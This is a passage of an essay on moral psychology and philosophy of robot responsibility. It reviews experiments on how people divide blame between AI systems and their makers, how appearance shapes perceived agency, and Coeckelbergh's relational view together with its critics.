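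The experiment is also limited because jurors had to divide a fixed total of fault, as in a real verdict, so any fault they gave the AI came out of somebody else's share. A juror could have been just as angry with the company and still have given it a smaller share. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who read about a moral violation saw more wrongness in the AI, but no more in the organisation, programmers or users behind it. They also cite work by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, who found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm by machines and expect developers to pay more.

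Some people may see no conflict between treating a machine as a moral agent and blaming the humans behind it. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) pools psychological experiments and finds that they fit the view that certain AI systems are moral agents, but that the people causally responsible for what the systems do deserve the praise or blame, whether or not they intended it. If most people think this way, calling a robot a moral agent would not necessarily protect its manufacturer from blame. The safest reading of the evidence is that people sometimes receive less blame when a robot is involved, and that which people benefit varies.

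### Appearance without ability

All these experiments measure attribution, meaning what people think about a machine. Attribution can change even when the machine's abilities stay the same. Suppose a manufacturer gives the pharmacy robot a face and a gentle voice but doesn't change its software. Patients might blame it more for a bad selection, or forgive it more readily, but it would select the same patients as before and stay at the same point on Asaro's scale.

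There is good evidence that a robot's appearance affects how people judge it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. However, looking more human does not always improve people's opinion of a robot. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants rated how moral each agent was from pictures alone, before it had made any decision. They rated the human highest and the android modelled closely on a real person lowest, below robots that looked much more mechanical.

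People also seem to judge chatbots by how human-like they are, even though chatbots have no face or body. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot for moral advice. Those who found chatbots more human-like and more alive also saw more agency in them, but perceived intelligence had no significant link to perceived agency. The survey cannot show which perception caused the other.

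Ladak and colleagues advise designers not to make machines too human-like when mistakes could do serious harm, because people might blame the machine instead of its makers. *Who is responsible* (2025) raises a similar concern, taking up the philosopher Dina Babushkina's argument that a blamed robot is an empty placeholder where a responsible person ought to be. It adds that the right person to blame for a robot's error is often its designer or manufacturer, not its user.

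### Coeckelbergh's reply

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that appearances matter morally in their own right. In a 2010 article on "moral appearances", he accepts that robots have no feelings and that nobody knows how to find out whether they ever will. But people cannot look into one another's minds either. A woman who trusts her neighbour relies on his face, words and behaviour, without proof that he feels guilt when he lets her down. Coeckelbergh suggests that engineers may one day build "quasi-moral" robots that convincingly appear to have emotions and to be moral. He thinks letting them into social life would be less troubling than it sounds, because human morality depends on appearances too.

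He similarly argues that moral consideration can depend on social relations, not only on hidden mental properties. *Should Robots Have Standing* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) presents this relational approach as a promising alternative to deciding a robot's status by properties such as consciousness. On this approach, the students who argued with Robovie were treating it as something that could owe them an explanation, not simply misunderstanding its software, and that relationship is part of what philosophers need to assess.

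The comparison with the neighbour is weaker than it looks. His appearance is decent evidence of what he is like, because he is the same kind of creature as the woman and would find it hard to fake kindness for twenty years. A manufacturer can easily give a robot an apologetic voice, and may have a financial reason to do so. Coeckelbergh could answer that a relationship involves more than a first impression, and that a nurse who worked with the robot for years would notice if it kept apologising without changing what it did. But then she would be learning about the robot's abilities, which the relational approach was supposed to make less important.

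Critics also object to basing a robot's moral standing on human reactions. Küçükuncular notes that gaze, closeness and touch can lead people to treat a robot as conscious, and reports warnings against mistaking such projections for real moral status. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the relational approach still puts humans at the centre, because it makes a robot's standing depend on how humans happen to respond to it.

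The relational approach is more convincing about how to treat robots than about whom to hold responsible. If a patient has grown fond of her care robot, that is a good reason not to scrap it in front of her, but her fondness doesn't excuse the hospital if the robot drops her.
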